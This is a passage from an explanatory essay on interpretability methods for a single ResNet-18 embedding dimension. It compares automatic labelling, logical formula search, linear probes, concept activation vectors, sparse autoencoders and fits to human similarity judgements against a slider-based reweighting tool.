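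For 100 of the averaged dimensions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for the method of Bykov and colleagues. This AUC compares generated pictures of the label with a control set. LINE had an advantage because it used the same image generator as the benchmark, but it still scored highest after Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different one.

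They also used another network to score how well real images fitted each dimension's label, then correlated those scores with the dimension's values. LINE again did best for this ResNet-18, but its average correlation was only about 0.06. Even a correct label can have a low correlation. If a label fits one photograph in a thousand and the values form bell curves, an AUC of 0.97 gives a correlation of only about 0.08. A label can therefore describe a dimension's peaks correctly but explain almost none of its variation across ordinary photographs. This could be true of "antler" and d244.

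*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a network that connects images with language. It feeds the network a blank white image, increases the activation of one feature, and has the attached language model describe the image. The description reflects what the network does with the feature, so it is more direct evidence of how the feature is used than the images that activate it most strongly.

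In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) compared the contributions of single units in a CLIP network with words. One unit matched "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Reducing each unit's contribution to a single direction lowered the network's accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, so describing each unit with one word would leave out part of its contribution. This method doesn't work directly on ResNet-18, which has no connection to text.

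### Searching for a logical formula

La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that looks for the best formula for a channel, such as "antlers or bare branches". It combines concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", and scores each formula by its IoU. The search uses the channel's grid of responses before averaging, and it needs photographs in which a person or another program has marked the area of every concept.

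Trying every formula would take about 280 trillion operations in a typical setting. The search avoids most of them by calculating the best score that any extension of a partial formula could reach. Suppose channel 244 responds strongly at 1,000 pixels. "Antlers" covers 400 of them and 300 others, so its IoU is 400 / 1,300, or 0.31. If a formula covers 3,000 pixels outside the strong area, adding concepts with "or" can raise its IoU to at most 1,000 / 4,000, or 0.25, because "or" never removes a pixel. That is below 0.31, so the search can discard all the formula's "or" extensions without scoring them.

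The guarantee covers only formulas built from the marked concepts. If nobody marked bare branches, the best formula can't include them. Within that limit, the result is better evidence about detection than a map of deer, because it counts both the places where the channel responds but there are no antlers and the places with antlers where it doesn't respond.

### Starting from the concept

A linear probe starts from the concept rather than the dimension. It takes images labelled for antlers and looks for the direction that best predicts the labels. Comparing that direction with d244 alone is the most direct test of whether d244 is the only dimension that encodes antlers, and reweighting has no equivalent test.

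The coefficients also show how close the antler direction is to d244. If the dimensions are standardised and the squared coefficients add up to 1, a coefficient of 0.95 on d244 means that the direction lies almost along that axis. If nine dimensions contributed equally, each would have a coefficient of 0.33. But a large coefficient can be misleading, because the probe may be using d244 only to cancel out trees, as with q in the earlier example.

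The concept activation vector (CAV) method also tests the network's output. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes the procedure. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings from those of random pictures. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For a category such as "zebra", the user then calculates the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the CAV would raise the probability of "zebra", and compares it with the shares for random concepts.

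Only a linear layer follows the embedding of ResNet-18, so a step along a direction with coefficients v_k changes the score of category c by Σₖ V_ck v_k for every image. The share is therefore always 0% or 100% if one counts scores instead of probabilities. For a direction consisting of d244 alone, the sum is the network weight from d244 to the category. The test is more informative in earlier layers.

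A CAV can pick up a confound from its training pictures, just as a map can. *Probing the Probes* (2025) checks for this by synthesising images that match the CAV's direction, and finds exaggerated features of the intended concepts, such as cars, cats and horses. One could synthesise an image for the antler direction and another for d244, then check whether both show antlers.

Janik and Sankaran's own tool closely resembles DeepVA. It uses PCA to plot images on a flat map, where the user rotates an arrow to choose a direction. The tool colours the images of one category by how a step in that direction would affect the network's output. The user can explore directions that don't line up with any single dimension, which sliders can't isolate. But the arrow can only point within the flat map, so the user can't explore most of the embedding's directions.

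### Learning new dimensions first

If the network's own dimensions are polysemantic, one can replace them before interpreting anything. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few items in a long list of new dimensions, called latents. For an embedding x, it computes

z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b)) and then x̂ = Dz + b

where z holds the latents, x̂ is the rebuilt embedding, W, D and b are trained numbers, and σ sets most latents to zero. In the earlier example of superposition, where four dimensions carried six concepts, an ideal autoencoder would have one latent for each concept.

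This method can also decompose d244, because the rebuilt value of d244 is a constant plus a contribution from each active latent. If one unit of an "antlers" latent adds 0.8 to d244 and one unit of a "bicycle wheels" latent adds 0.7, then d244 mixes the two.

A sparse autoencoder's latents still need to be interpreted. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the channels of a convolutional network, then interpreted each latent from the 20 images that activated it most and one synthetic image. One would use the same methods to interpret d244 directly, and they would have the same weaknesses.

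In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from two larger networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and tested how well the latents matched people's labels for bird features and everyday objects. Groups of up to three latents matched the labels consistently better than single latents. For instance, one latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies, but neither alone would match "striped belly". For CLIP, even the groups matched the labels much less well than linear probes on the same embeddings.

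Next, they edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. With one common design trained on the bird pictures, lengthening the list of latents, up to 2,048, improved the match with the labels, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches were probably due to confounds or chance. Even dimensions that researchers design to be interpretable often fail to match a single concept, which is a reason not to expect d244 to match one.

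### Predicting people's judgements of similarity

Psychologists have used weighted dimensions for another purpose, to predict how similar two pictures look to people. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs among 120 animal pictures, and did the same for five other sets. They modelled the similarity of images i and j as

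sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the value of image i on dimension k and wₖ is that dimension's weight. As in inverse WMDS, there is one weight per dimension and human judgements determine all of them. But in DeepVA, nobody checked the weights on judgements that the search hadn't used.

Peterson and colleagues did check. The table shows the share of variation in the ratings that the best network, VGG, explained.

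| Pictures | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% |

The last column is the fairest test, because a new pair can still consist of two familiar images. The fitted weights helped much less there, and they depended on the subject. Weights fitted to animals explained only 11% of the variation for fruits, less than equal weights did. A weight that works on photographs of deer may likewise be of little use for images of other subjects.

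*Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (Attarian, Roads and Mozer, 2020) predicted which of two bird pictures people found more similar to a third. The original embedding predicted 67.8% of held-out choices correctly, Peterson's method of one weight per dimension predicted 78.0%, and the best linear transformation, which can also mix dimensions, predicted 90.3%. Attarian et al. consider the axes arbitrary, which probably goes too far given the effect of ReLU. But the gap between 78.0% and 90.3% shows how much accuracy one can lose by only reweighting the dimensions.

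*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fits a separate set of 1,792 weights for each participant from their judgements of 100 images, then predicts that person's judgements for about 9,000 images.

Reweighting doesn't always work. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) fitted weights to brain recordings of people viewing street scenes. The reweighted features matched the brain data worse than a control without fitted weights in 15 of 16 cases, though a map made with those weights could still have looked reasonable.

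This approach does not identify the concept that d244 encodes. A high weight would show that people's similarity judgements follow d244 but not why, and a low weight could mean that correlated dimensions had received some of the weight instead. The approach would suit the antler test better if people judged only how similar two deer's antlers were. One could then fit the weights to some of the deer and predict the judgements for the rest.

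### What the slider adds

The table compares the methods as they would be used on d244. The last column gives the strongest claim each method can support when done well.

| Method | What the user supplies | What varies | What it returns | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Images and a few drags or slider moves | Weight of d244 in the distance | A map that d244 partly or wholly orders | Separation |
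| Sorted list | Images | Nothing | Images in order of d244 | Detection, with varied images and labels for a sample |
| Activation maximisation | Full access to the network | Pixels of a picture | A picture with a very high d244 | Part of detection: one pattern raises d244 |
| Automatic labelling (LINE) | A language model and an image generator | The label | Ranked labels with example pictures | Detection, after a test on real photographs |
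| Logical formulas | Photographs with every concept marked | The formula | The best-fitting formula | Detection, among the marked concepts |
| Linear probe | Labels for antlers | Coefficients of all 512 dimensions | A direction for antlers | Sole carriage, by comparison with d244 alone |
| Concept activation vector | Pictures with antlers and random pictures | Position along the direction | The direction's effect on each category | Use, but of the direction and not of d244 |
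| Sparse autoencoder | Thousands of embeddings | The dimensions themselves | Latents that add up to d244 | Detection, by a latent |
| Fit to similarity judgements | Many human judgements | All the weights at once | Weights and a held-out score | Separation, on new images |

Reweighting requires less preparation than most of these methods. It needs no labels, and it shows the whole collection in order, including the ambiguous cases in the middle. A person can guess what d244 encodes, move the slider and see within seconds whether the deer group together. The sorted list has the same advantages, takes less computation and avoids the distortion of projecting 512 dimensions onto two.

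The list doesn't provide a way to narrow 512 dimensions to a handful of candidates, which DeepVA does after a user drags a few images. But dragging three deer images to one side and three bird images to the other amounts to labelling six images. A computer could use those labels to rank all 512 dimensions by how well they separate the two groups, without fitting any weights. Dragging has an advantage when the user has something other than two groups in mind, such as a gradual order or several clusters that are easier to arrange than to name.

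The map is also useful for looking at several dimensions together, but it only shows something simpler displays can't when a concept depends on three or more at once. For two dimensions, such as d10 and d244, an ordinary scatter plot works as well and has labelled axes.
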